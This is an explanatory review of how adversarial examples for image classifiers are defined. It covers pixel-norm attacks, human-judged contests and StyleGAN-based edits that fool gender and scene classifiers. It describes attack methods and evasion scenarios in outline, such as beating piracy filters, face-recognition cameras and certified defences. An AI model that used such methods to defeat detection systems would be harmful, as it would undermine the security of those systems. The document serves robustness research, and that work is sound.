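# Whether style, viewpoint and other large label-preserving image changes count as adversarial perturbations

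## What an adversarial example is, and where the definitions part

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known kind, someone changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small to see. For example, a model that recognised a panda in the original photograph classifies the altered one as a gibbon. Since 2018, researchers have produced similar errors with visible changes, such as a new colour, a different texture, altered facial features or an odd camera angle. They disagree about whether the resulting pictures are adversarial examples.

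The models discussed here are image classifiers. A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as the thousand object names in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. We write $F(x)$ for the label that the classifier $F$ gives to the image $x$. The classifier makes an error when $F(x)$ differs from the image's true label, which is the correct answer for the task at hand. No instrument can measure true labels, so in practice researchers ask people for them.

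### The pixel attack and its stand-in for the label

The standard attack starts from an image $x$ that the classifier gets right and looks for a second image $x'$ such that

$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad F(x') \neq F(x).$$

The double bars stand for a norm, which reduces the differences between two images to one number, and $\epsilon$, the pixel-norm limit, is the largest value that number may take. Three norms are common. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and $L_0$ is the number of pixel values that changed.

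Finding such an $x'$ is easy. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a one-step method that works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the classifier's measured error, then moves every value by $\epsilon$ in that direction. These small changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, they shift the output by $\epsilon m n$, so changes too small to see can have a large effect if the image has enough pixels.

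Neither condition in the formula includes the true label. The distance limit is meant to keep that label unchanged, and the reasoning goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example". They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer, and for every sample they tried, they found one that was hard to see. In one set of pictures, the network classified every altered image as an ostrich. They assumed that a small perturbation cannot change what kind of object an image shows. If that is right, $x'$ can be given the same label as $x$ without anyone looking at it.

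Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the precision of the image format. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything below 1/255 of the brightness range. Yet in the same paper they allowed changes of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the handwritten digits of a dataset called MNIST. They reasoned that these pixels record little more than ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits without difficulty. This standard requires the digits to stay legible but allows the changes to be visible. They also described training on such images as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points.

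In a lecture four years later, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow called it a misconception that the aim is to keep changes imperceptible. Asking people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive, he said, so researchers copy the label from a nearby image. The limit on the size of a change should be as large as it can be while the class stays the same. He also showed how much the choice of norm matters. Among the MNIST digits he compared, a 4 and a 9 were only 2.83 apart in $L_2$, while a 4 covered in random noise was 4.8 from its clean version. $L_\infty$ put these cases in the right order, with at least 0.76 between digits of different classes and 0.3 between the noisy 4 and its clean version.

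So a small distance is evidence, with exceptions, that the label is unchanged, but it doesn't follow that a large distance is evidence of a new label. Szegedy and colleagues noted in 2013 that views of one object from different angles are relatively far apart in pixel space and still share a label, but the pixel attack leaves out such pairs.

### Three definitions

Goodfellow observed in the same lecture that the field had no accepted definition and that usage had drifted. Three definitions remain in circulation.

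**Closeness to an original.** In the oldest usage, an adversarial example is a slightly altered copy of a real image that makes the model answer wrongly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with this definition. Most versions leave the true label implicit, but Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) make it explicit in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. Their definition requires that an oracle $o$, which stands for human judgement, give both images the same label, and that the classifier get only the original right.

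**An unchanged true label.** Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, dropped the distance. With $\Omega$ for the human visual system, they asked for any image $x^*$ such that

$$\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x) \quad \text{and} \quad F(x^*) \neq F(x).$$

Hosseini and Poovendran allow a change of any size, provided people would still give both images the same class. They add that an ordinary photograph the classifier gets wrong is then an adversarial example with zero perturbation. Strictly, this does not follow from their formula, which requires the classifier to give the original and the altered image different answers, and here the two images are identical. It follows instead from comparing the classifier's answer with the true label. Song and colleagues make this comparison when they define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image in the oracle's domain for which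 $o(x) \neq F(x)$. Their definition needs no original image, but it also counts every routine test error as an adversarial example.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) bring a form of closeness back into the label definition by requiring altered images to look about as genuine as real photographs. The original must have exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right, and people must most often give the altered image that same label while the classifier does not. People also rate how genuine the pictures look, from −2 to +2, and the average scores for altered and real images must be within a small tolerance of each other, 0.2 in their experiments. In a study with 346 participants, all six attacks they tested failed this last condition, including Hosseini and Poovendran's recolouring. A picture can therefore satisfy the 2018 label definition and fail the 2025 one,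 although its label and the classifier's answer are the same under both.

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines adversarial examples as inputs "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". According to Goodfellow, who coined the term and helped write this definition, the perturbation doesn't have to be small. He counts a photograph he took of an apple inside a mesh bag, because he deliberately looked for a setting that would confuse a vision model. He also argues that the attack doesn't have to succeed, because if only successful attempts counted, a model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

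Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt this wording in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They hold that the important thing about such an input is that an adversary supplied it, so researchers need to specify what the attacker is allowed to do. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set a similar limit in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST. They exclude flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures when nobody is attacking.

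The attacker definition still depends on the true label, because somebody has to know the correct answer to tell whether the classifier made a mistake. Goodfellow's view is that human labellers may be the best available approximation to the correct answer in object recognition, but that they do not define it, since people fall for optical illusions too. The attacker definition drops the requirement that an image be derived from an original, and adds a condition about who made it and why. Two identical files can therefore differ in status because a malicious person made one and the other came from a holiday camera. That is reasonable when studying who might break into a system, but it is an odd way to sort images when studying what a classifier has learned to recognise.

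### One photograph, three changes

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a white mug on a dark desk. Someone then makes three new versions: the whole picture shifted sideways by one pixel, the mug recoloured green, and the same mug photographed again from above. The classifier labels all three "bowl".

| Change | Within a small pixel-norm limit? | Same true label? | Designed by an attacker to cause a mistake? |
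|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by one pixel | No, though it looks identical | Yes | Depends on who shifted it, and why |
| Recoloured green | No | Yes | Depends on who recoloured it, and why |
| Re-shot from above | No | Yes, if judges still see a mug | Depends on who took it, and why |

Gilmer and colleagues point out that a one-pixel shift, as in the first row, is subtle to a person but, for most images, large in any pixel norm. This is because pixel values change sharply at edges. Where a white mug meets a dark desk, a shift can change a pixel's brightness from 0.1 to 0.9 (invented figures). That change of 0.8 is about 50 times the limit of 4/255, or about 0.016, that the classifier attacked by Fazlija and colleagues was trained against. Anyone who uses the closeness definition must therefore choose between closeness in pixel values, which excludes the shifted mug, and closeness as a person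 sees it, which includes the mug but leaves the definition without a formula.

The first two definitions give different results for recolouring. The change is large by either reading of closeness, but a green mug is still a mug. If the labels were instead "white mug" and "green mug", the same edit would change the true label, and "green mug" would be the correct output.

The view from above is the hardest of the three. From directly overhead, a mug is a circle with a stub on one side, and if the handle is out of sight, judges might well say "bowl" themselves. We would have to ask them before we could apply the label definition. The attacker definition is also hard to apply, because if "bowl" is a defensible answer, it is unclear whether the classifier has made a mistake.

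### Generators, and why their layers differ

Shifting or recolouring a picture takes a few lines of code. Turning a head, or giving a face a different jaw, takes a program that can redraw the image, and researchers often use a generator for this. A generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The numbers are its latent variables, and one can think of them as a bank of sliders without captions: each setting gives a picture, and a nudge to the sliders gives a somewhat different one. In the type called a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. ("Adversarial" here refers to that contest and has nothing to do with attacks on classifiers.)

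An attacker with a generator can search over its latent variables instead of over pixels. Song and colleagues used a generator that also takes a class as input. They set the class to, for example, a handwritten 3, then adjusted the latent variables until the target classifier assigned the generated image to a different class.

Some generators allow finer control over what changes. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe StyleGAN, which builds a picture in 18 layers, two at each resolution from 4×4 up to 1024×1024. A first network converts the latent variables into another list of 512 numbers, which is used to compute each layer's "style", a set of scaling factors and offsets for its internal feature maps. An attacker can alter the style at a single layer, and the kind of change that results depends on the layer.

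This is largely because of the grid's resolution. At 4×4 the generator has sixteen cells, each corresponding to a patch 256 pixels wide in the finished image. This stage can set the general arrangement, which later layers fill in, but it can't place anything as small as an eyelash. By 1024×1024 the arrangement is already set, and only surface detail remains to be added. Each style also controls only one processing step before the next style overrides it, because every layer rescales its features before applying its own style.

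Karras and colleagues showed the effect by taking some layers' styles from one generated face and the rest from another. Styles copied at 4×4 and 8×8 resolution carried over pose, face shape, general hair style and eyeglasses. Those at 16×16 and 32×32 carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and those from 64×64 upwards carried over mainly the colour scheme and fine texture. Early layers thus give coarse changes, to pose, viewpoint or shape, and late layers give fine ones, to texture and edges. Colour also comes from the late layers, but a new colour scheme can alter nearly every pixel, so a "fine" change can still be large in pixel norm.

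### Counting an attack as a success

If an attack has no pixel-norm limit, the altered image may not keep its original label. For example, an image generator might redraw a mug as a bowl, and a classifier that then labels it "bowl" is correct. To account for this, the validated success rate is the share of all attacked images that fool the model and still have their original label according to human judges.

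Take some invented numbers. A researcher edits 100 images, and for 90 of them the classifier no longer gives the original label. Judges look at those 90 and say that 27 now show a different class. That leaves 63 images on which the classifier is wrong about an unchanged object, and the validated success rate is 63%, not 90%. (Dividing 63 by 90 gives 70%, which is the share of apparent successes that survive inspection and a different quantity.)

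Song and colleagues counted in nearly this way. They showed each generated image to five paid workers, who could also answer that it belonged to no class, and took the majority vote as the true label. One of their targets was a digit classifier mathematically guaranteed to resist any pixel attack within a limit of 0.1 on 94.2% of test digits. They made 1,000 images for each digit. The classifier labeled none of them as the intended digit, so the success rate depended only on the workers' votes. The vote matched the intended digit for 88.8% of the images overall, but for only 57.3% of those meant to be a 1. As Song and colleagues say, the result does not break the guarantee, which never covered images made from scratch.

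Such checks are far from universal. In a review of work on unrestricted attacks, Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers did not evaluate image quality at all and that others relied on automated scores that predict human perception poorly. Even a study with human raters may have asked whether an image looks natural or altered, rather than what it shows. A person can see that the picture of the green mug was altered and still call the object a mug, or can find a picture natural even though it now shows a bowl.

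## Two 2018 proposals: rules for the attacker and a contest judged by people

If an adversarial example is whatever an attacker designs to cause a mistake, we need to know what the attacker is allowed to do. In 2018 two groups of researchers, most of them at Google, tried to specify this. In July Gilmer and colleagues set out several possible sets of rules and asked which matched threats to real systems. In September *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture and people would decide what it showed. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers.

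### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues treat an attack as a game between an attacker and a defender. The rules cover the attacker's goal, their knowledge of the model, the order of moves, and the "action space", which is the set of inputs the attacker may supply. The five action spaces differ in whether the attacker must start from an image someone else picked, and in what conditions the submitted image must meet. The last column of this table follows from their definitions, though they do not sort changes of style and viewpoint themselves.

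| Action space | Starting image | Requirement | Scenario | New style or viewpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | A person can't tell it from the original | None found | No |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | It clearly shows the same content, such as the same person | Pirated boxing match | Yes, while the content stays recognisable |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It looks to a person like a real input | Disguised face at a guarded entrance | Yes, if it looks genuine |
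| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries some required content, such as any cat | Spam images | Yes, while it carries that content |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Stolen phone with a face lock | Yes |

The boxing match is the clearest case for allowing large changes. Someone streams a pay-per-view fight to people who haven't paid, and a program compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast to shut down copies. The pirate has to evade the program while keeping the fight easy enough to follow. The audience is on the pirate's side and will put up with odd cropping or a wide border. Gilmer and colleagues note that real pirates already do such things, and that some film a television screen. Re-filming changes the viewpoint, colour and texture of every frame, which no small pixel-norm limit would permit, but the program should still identify the stream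 as the protected fight.

Preserving content can require more than preserving a label. In another of their scenarios, an attacker wants to get compromising pictures of a particular person past a social network's automatic filter. Any edit will do as long as that person stays recognisable. A picture of somebody else might have the same label, "prohibited", but would be useless to the attacker. Similarly, the recoloured mug from the previous section is acceptable if the attacker needs to show a mug, but perhaps not if they need to show a particular white mug.

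The constraint on non-suspicious inputs is that they must look plausible. Suppose a group of people banned from a site wants to get any one member past its face-recognition cameras. The guards don't know the banned faces, but they check that every face is visible and watch for strange behaviour. A different hair colour or a false nose could get past the guards even if it changed the person's appearance a lot, while a small pattern printed on the cheek might fool the cameras but alert the guards.

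In the remaining two action spaces, there may be no original image for the result to be close to. Spammers compose their pictures from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a mask also has no human observer to satisfy.

### The search for a threat that needs invisible changes

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system where an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could detect, and found no compelling example. Stealth often helps an attacker by providing deniability, and it may keep an attack working for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one, or start from a different image.

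They also examined scenarios that earlier papers had offered as motivation. One was a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it. It is much easier to put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and knocking it down works in any light and from any angle. Another was a licence plate that traffic cameras misread. A misreading would only lead a person to review the photograph, so a driver would do better to use a spray that overexposes it.

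Gilmer and colleagues searched informally, and they describe their own scenarios as sketches. Still, they counted well over fifty recent papers that used small-norm rules, and they knew of no applied work that had used those rules to secure a real system.

They add that if the attacker receives a random starting image, the simplest attack is to submit it unchanged and hope that the classifier gets it wrong. Many defences against small changes raise the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack more likely to work. Goodfellow disagreed with part of this argument in a subsection under his own name. He wrote that, for security, the share of possible inputs that a model gets wrong usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it.

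Gilmer and colleagues then ran a small experiment with visible changes on the strongest known defence for the MNIST digits, a classifier that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 in $L_\infty$. One attack changed the background freely but left the digit and a two-pixel margin around it intact. People could still read the digits, but the classifier got every one of them wrong. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

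The altered digits were so far from the originals that a norm limit large enough to allow them would also have allowed digits of other classes. Raising $\epsilon$ therefore can't make a limit on pixel changes work as a limit on changes to content.

### What speaks for the pixel norm

Pixel norms have practical advantages over the rule that "the content stays the same". *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) criticises norms for treating all images and all directions of change alike, but it also explains why they are a natural starting point. The formula is the same for every task and is easy to evaluate. If an attack pushes an image past the limit, a quick calculation brings it back inside. Researchers who use the same limit are working on the same problem, so their results can go on one leaderboard. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler,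 Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) likewise credits well-defined metrics with making studies comparable.

A formula also makes proofs possible. The digit classifier that Song and colleagues attacked had a guarantee covering every image within 0.1 of a given one. Nobody knows how to state such a guarantee for every image that people would still read as a 3.

Gilmer and colleagues agree that there is no obvious function for checking whether a change preserves content, and that measurable rules had encouraged a great deal of research. They reply that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the small-norm attack as a toy problem whose solution would help elsewhere, but the best solutions at the time essentially trained on the metric itself and seemed not to help against other kinds of attack.

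Measuring robustness within a norm is also harder than measuring the norm. Finding out whether a classifier makes any mistake within the limit is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case. Researchers therefore usually run an attack and report how often it succeeds, so a weak attack makes the defence look strong. Gilmer and colleagues cite work showing that 18 proposed defences were less robust than first reported. The pattern has continued. Carlini (2024), in *yet another broken defense*, describes breaking a defence that a leading conference had accepted. Its developers supplied a fix, and he broke that too by changing one line of code, for the third time.

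Brown and colleagues estimated that a norm guarantee allowing pixel changes of up to 16, on a scale from 0 to 255, around every ImageNet test image would cover fewer than one in $10^{4494}$ of all possible images of that size. (Their formula gives a far smaller share, about one in $10^{47354}$.) This is less damaging than it looks, because nearly all possible images are random static that nobody would want to classify. The more serious gap is among recognisable pictures, such as the digits with altered backgrounds.

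As an alternative, Gilmer and colleagues suggest collecting families of changes that people accept as content-preserving, training a model on some of them, and testing it on the rest. This tests large changes without a mathematical definition of content. It offers no guarantee against an attacker who invents a new family, and someone still has to decide which changes to include.

Their criticism applies to papers that claim to improve security. They say researchers may have other reasons to study small changes, such as understanding how networks generalise or differ from human vision. Goodfellow adds that this basic research may help security later. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* defends robustness research on similar grounds, as a search for fundamental insights more than immediate protection for deployed systems.

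*Position* (2025), a paper about adversarial research on language models, is more pessimistic. It argues that a decade of work made slow progress even on small perturbations, and that the field has since moved to problems that are harder to define and evaluate. These difficulties are a good reason to value a precise test when studying how sensitive a network is, but they don't rule out counting a re-filmed boxing match as an adversarial example, since the pirate doesn't have to choose a problem that researchers can measure.

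### Bird or bicycle

Brown and colleagues had no formula, so they chose a task on which people would hardly ever disagree. A classifier has to say whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. People can do this reliably for almost any clear picture, and machine-learning models can reach perfect accuracy on ordinary test images.

In the proposed contest, defenders submit classifiers that answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. To qualify, a classifier must abstain on no more than 20% of a private set of clean images and label the rest correctly. It may abstain on any attacked image. Attackers can inspect the trained model and the code used to train and run it. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) allows them to take photographs, render 3D scenes, combine pictures or use a generator. They don't have to start from a given image or stay within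 a set distance of one.

One mistake is enough to break a defence. If all the judges agree that a picture shows a bird and the classifier labels it a bicycle, the attacker wins. The first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half the prize pool.

At least three people judge each submitted image. They say whether it contains a bird, or a depiction of one, and then answer the same question about a bicycle. The strongest answer, "definitely yes", also means the judge is confident no other judge will guess "no". An image counts only if every judge answers "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object must also take up at least half the image, with no part cut off or hidden. It must be a real bird or bicycle, not a toy, drawing or sculpture, although a photorealistic computer rendering is allowed.

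These rules exclude a picture of a bird riding a bicycle, which is ambiguous, and an aerial view of a park, in which nothing is obvious. Defenders can appeal to a review board if they think the judges have accepted an ambiguous picture. The board must also check every rejected image before it awards the main prize, in case one was a valid attack.

Under these rules, a sparrow recoloured purple or a bicycle photographed from near the ground could be a valid attack, as long as every judge is certain of the label. A photograph redrawn as an oil painting would probably be disqualified because it is a depiction, even if everyone could name the bird. In an equivalent contest about mugs and bowls, one hesitant judge would be enough to exclude the mug seen from above.

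The contest therefore makes its labels reliable by leaving out hard cases, so it is hard to dispute that the classifier was wrong when an attacker breaks a defence. But when a defence survives, we still do not know how it handles pictures that people find difficult or pictures on which it abstains.

The main contest seems never to have opened. The organisers began with a warm-up in which defenders faced fixed attacks, two that altered pixels and one that rotated and shifted the image. According to the code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, an undefended network trained on ImageNet scored 92.2% against rotations and shifts but 1.6% against one of the pixel attacks. These figures count only the 80% of images that each model kept after abstaining on the rest. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100% on every test.

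The organisers wrote that they were verifying this result and preparing to launch the full contest. A copy of the repository's front page on Ecosyste.ms dates that note to April 2020. Good First Issue's listing *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, updated in December 2025, still shows the last code change as 17 September 2020.

The perfect score is not a substitute for the open contest. Brown and colleagues had shown that a trivial defence could stop both pixel attacks by adding random noise to each image and rounding the classifier's output to 0 or 1. They had planned the open contest because beating a fixed list of attacks proves little. The judges' rules helped to build the bird-and-bicycle dataset, but were never tested against attackers trying to win money with borderline pictures.

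### A majority vote on pairs

A later competition did put altered images in front of people. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe a final round in which contestants' programs altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Five annotators saw each altered picture next to its original and voted on whether the content had changed. Annotators also rated image quality, and the total score was

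$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i} c_i\, q_i.$$

The sum runs over the altered images that fooled the classifier. For image $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the majority judged the content unchanged and 0 otherwise, and $q_i$ is the average quality rating, at most 5. Adding up the $c_i$ alone and dividing by 5,000 gives the validated success rate.

The two voting rules can give very different results. If judges answer independently and 60% of people still see the original object in an altered picture, three judges will all see it only 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), while at least three out of five will see it 68% of the time. For a picture that 90% of people still recognise, the figures are 73% and 99%. Requiring unanimity rejects about a quarter of fairly clear pictures, and a majority vote often accepts pictures that many people would label differently.

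Requiring the judges to be unanimous makes sense when one image can break a defence and win a prize, while a majority vote suits an estimate over thousands of images, though it helps to publish how the votes were split.

The annotators also saw the original image, which judges in the bird-or-bicycle contest would not have seen. Someone who sees a photograph of a lizard beside a distorted copy knows what the copy is meant to show, and may recognise a lizard they would have missed in the copy alone. The contest judges' answers would be closer to what we usually mean by an image's true label, which shouldn't depend on knowing where the image came from.

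Using pairs also made closeness to the original matter again in an "unrestricted" competition, because the top quality level was for images that looked basically the same as the original. In the earlier rounds, the automatic score included LPIPS, a neural-network measure of visual difference, which Chen and colleagues added to stop contestants from submitting unrelated pictures they had found online. The precaution is sensible, but it also penalises new viewpoints and strong style changes that leave the label intact.

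The winning entry, described in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022), shows the effect. Its method tries increasing limits on the pixel change and stops at the first one that fools a separate set of models. It measures the change in $L_\infty$, the norm that the competition was meant to move away from. The entry scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000.

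### Models in place of human judges

A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, can answer questions about a picture, so it can be a cheaper alternative to human judges. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a human study of one attack costs about £215. Having OpenAI's GPT-4o rate nearly 3,000 attacked images would cost about $4.90.

Like the human raters, GPT-4o judged whether each picture looked genuine, not what it showed. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real and 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks as modified. For the other two attacks, it rated only 61% and 29% of the images as modified. The 29% was for the attack that people also found most convincing. On the study's scale from −2 to +2, people gave those images an average of −0.52, while GPT-4o gave them +0.50.

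In work from 2026, model judges mostly grade other models' answers, with mixed results. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compared an automatic judge with human decisions on 300 answers and found 99% agreement. In the three disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that the human accepted. But the judge was given the correct answer along with the image, so it only had to compare two answers. In an adversarial image test, the judge has to determine the correct answer for the altered image itself.

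*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) covers a harder task, in which judges decided whether a model's response was really about the image it had been shown. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with people and 1 is perfect agreement, a judge that could see the image scored 0.63 and one that read only the text scored 0.47. People considered about 40% of the better judge's flags to be false alarms.

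It also matters whether a "human" labeller is a person. *VisInject* (2026) checked one model judge against what it calls a human labeller, but that labeller was another model, Claude Opus 4.7. Two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so this comparison can't show that either would agree with people.

Gilmer and colleagues raised a related concern in 2018, that some of the best available measures of whether two images share the same content rely on deep neural networks. These are the same methods whose robustness the measures are meant to test. If a model judges the labels, both the classifier and the judge might mistake an altered mug for a bowl. Researchers would then record a change of label and discard a real error. To find out how often this happens, they would need people to label a sample of altered images from each attack, because GPT-4o's accuracy varied widely between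 attacks.

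## Bedrooms and faces edited through the layers of StyleGAN

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, attacked classifiers by editing pictures inside StyleGAN. They used LSUN, which contains scenes and objects such as bedrooms, cars and cats, and CelebA-HQ, which contains 30,000 portraits that the classifier had to label as men or women. They asked people to label a large sample of the edited LSUN images, and people nearly always gave the original labels. They did not collect such labels for the faces, although some of the edits changed features that people use to tell men from women.

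### How the attack works

An attacker can alter two kinds of input to StyleGAN's generator $g$, which produces an image $x = g(y, \eta)$. The styles $y$ are the scaling factors and offsets at each layer. The noise variables $\eta$ are grids of random numbers that the generator adds at each layer. Karras and colleagues, who built StyleGAN, found that the styles control high-level attributes such as pose and identity, while the noise controls random details such as freckles and how the hair falls.

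The attack usually begins with a picture that StyleGAN has generated from random numbers. The classifier gives each class a probability; $p(x)$ stands for the whole list. The attacker picks the class $\ell$ with the lowest probability and changes the styles step by step to make the classifier favour it:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{y}\, J(p(g(y_t, \eta_t)), \ell)\big).$$

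Here $J$ is the loss, a number that falls as the probability of class $\ell$ rises. The sign of its gradient $\nabla_y J$ shows whether to raise or lower each style value, and $\epsilon$ is the step size. This is Goodfellow's one-step pixel method from 2014, repeated several times and applied to the generator's inputs. A matching rule with step size $\delta$ changes the noise.

Poursaeed and colleagues also give a version that raises the loss for the correct class, but found it less effective. In a targeted attack, $\ell$ is the wrong class the attacker wants.

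The attack stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer. With $\epsilon = 0.004$, fooling the LSUN classifiers took an average of 6.8 steps when only the styles changed, and 3.7 when only the noise changed, with a noise step of $\delta = 0.2$. For faces, the averages were 7.3 and 6.2, with $\delta = 0.1$. For a real photograph, the attack first searches for styles and noise that make StyleGAN reproduce it closely, and then edits those.

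The attacker can also limit the edit to some of the 18 layers. In a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, the styles of the early layers control the camera's viewpoint, those of the middle layers the furniture, and those of the late layers the colours and the details of materials. Poursaeed and colleagues edited the first six, middle six and last six layers separately, and found images that fooled the classifier each time. People could hardly see the noise edits, but style edits could change the colour scheme or the pose, and sometimes added or removed an object.

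### What "realistic" requires

The update rule has no pixel-norm limit. Instead, Poursaeed and colleagues require an adversarial image to be "visually indistinguishable from real images". The comparison is with real images in general, not with the picture the attack started from, so a bedroom can lose a chair and still meet the requirement. The researchers report that their edited pictures resemble the originals despite large distances in pixel norm, but they don't require this resemblance.

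They rely on the generator to keep the images realistic, and they checked the result by asking paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether pictures were real or generated. The workers judged 74.7% of unedited StyleGAN pictures to be real, compared with 74.3% of those with edited noise and 70.8% of those with edited styles, so editing made the pictures only slightly less convincing. The workers also judged 2,400 real photographs, but Poursaeed and colleagues give no figure for these, so readers can't compare the generated pictures with real ones.

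Later attacks use different generators but keep a similar standard. In *AdvDiffuser*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) use a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise in stages, and describe unrestricted adversarial examples as "semantically plausible". In *DiffAdvMAP*, Pan, Chen and Zhang write that such images could still look more natural.

A realistic picture can have a new label, though, as with the mug redrawn as a bowl. An edit that turned a man's face into a woman's could pass this test.

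### The vote on LSUN images

To check the labels, Poursaeed and colleagues used 2,400 style-edited and 2,400 noise-edited images, with 200 of each kind from each of ten scene categories and from cars and cats. Three workers chose a label for each image from a list that included "Other". The majority vote matched the original label for 98.7% of the style-edited images and 99.7% of the noise-edited ones, so about 31 and 7 images failed the check, respectively.

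An image could pass the majority vote even if one of its three workers disagreed. If all the images were equally clear and the workers answered independently, a 98.7% majority rate would mean that about 93% of individual votes were right, and that all three workers were right for only 81% of the images. In practice the wrong votes probably fell mostly on a few unclear images, which would make unanimity more common. The 98.7% rate is still good evidence that the edits seldom changed the label. The undefended scene classifier got none of its edited test images right, so the validated success rate for style edits must have been close to 98.7%.

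These images satisfy the label definition of an adversarial example even though they are far from their originals in pixel norm. They also show that a coarse change, such as viewing a bedroom from another corner, can leave the label unchanged.

The choice of generator probably helped preserve the label. StyleGAN takes no class as input, and the version described for the bedroom edits was trained on bedrooms. It learned to make little else, so even a clumsy edit will rarely produce a kitchen.

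Poursaeed and colleagues also tested 400 style-edited and 400 noise-edited pictures of cars and cats on a certified classifier by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues. That classifier uses randomized smoothing, which means it classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. This makes it possible to prove that the answer will stay the same for any change below a certain $L_2$ distance. The classifier's accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on noise edits and 21.7% on style edits. Poursaeed and colleagues had designed the edits to fool a different, undefended network, so the errors carried over from that network to the certified classifier.

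Changed labels can't explain most of this drop. Even if all 31 or so failed style edits had been of cars and cats, they would make up less than 8% of the 400, while accuracy fell by 41 points. Poursaeed and colleagues also don't say whether the "clean" images were photographs or unedited StyleGAN pictures. If they were photographs, the classifier may have done worse on the edited pictures partly because those were generated.

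They say that their attack breaks the certified defence, but the proof behind that defence covers only changes that are small in $L_2$ norm, so the proof remains valid. The same is true of the guarantee for the digit classifier that Song and colleagues attacked.

### The faces

For the faces, Poursaeed and colleagues attacked a gender classifier supplied by Karras and colleagues, with edits that made it classify men as women and women as men. They write that the edits altered various facial features but preserved identity, and note that some women's faces became more masculine and some men lost their beards. These changes occurred both in faces StyleGAN had generated and in faces it had reproduced from photographs.

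The edit removed a beard, which people use as evidence when they judge the picture, and it moved the face toward the classifier's new answer. This doesn't prove that the label changed, because a man without a beard is still a man. Whether it changed also depends on whether a gender label refers to a person or to how a face looks. If a woman's face now looks like a man's to most people, a classifier trained to match their labels is right to call it male.

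The label vote covered only LSUN, so the validated success rate for faces is unknown. Some of the classifier's new answers may have been correct.

We can't apply the LSUN figure to the faces either. CelebA-HQ contains both men and women, so a generator trained on it can produce both, along with faces whose gender people would find hard to judge. The bedroom generator has no such range of images between two classes. Poursaeed and colleagues also don't say how they decided the original gender label of a face generated by StyleGAN. If they took it from the classifier, the attack might begin with a face that people would already label differently.

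A vote on gender was practical at the time. Song and colleagues had used the earlier and less detailed CelebA faces in 2018, and the task was gender classification, according to the code notes on the ermongroup GitHub account. They took workers' votes as the true labels and reported success rates above 84% on all their datasets. To get a comparable figure for the StyleGAN attack, researchers would need to ask people the same question about the edited and unedited faces.

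### What the attack would do to a perfect classifier

Faces are an example of a more general problem. Let $h(x)$ be the true label of an image, as people judge it, and imagine a classifier $F^*$ that always agrees with them, so that $F^*(x) = h(x)$ for every image. The attack starts from an image with true label $c$ and stops when it finds an image $x'$ that the classifier no longer labels $c$. Then

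$$F^*(x') \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad F^*(x') = h(x'), \quad \text{so} \quad h(x') \neq c.$$

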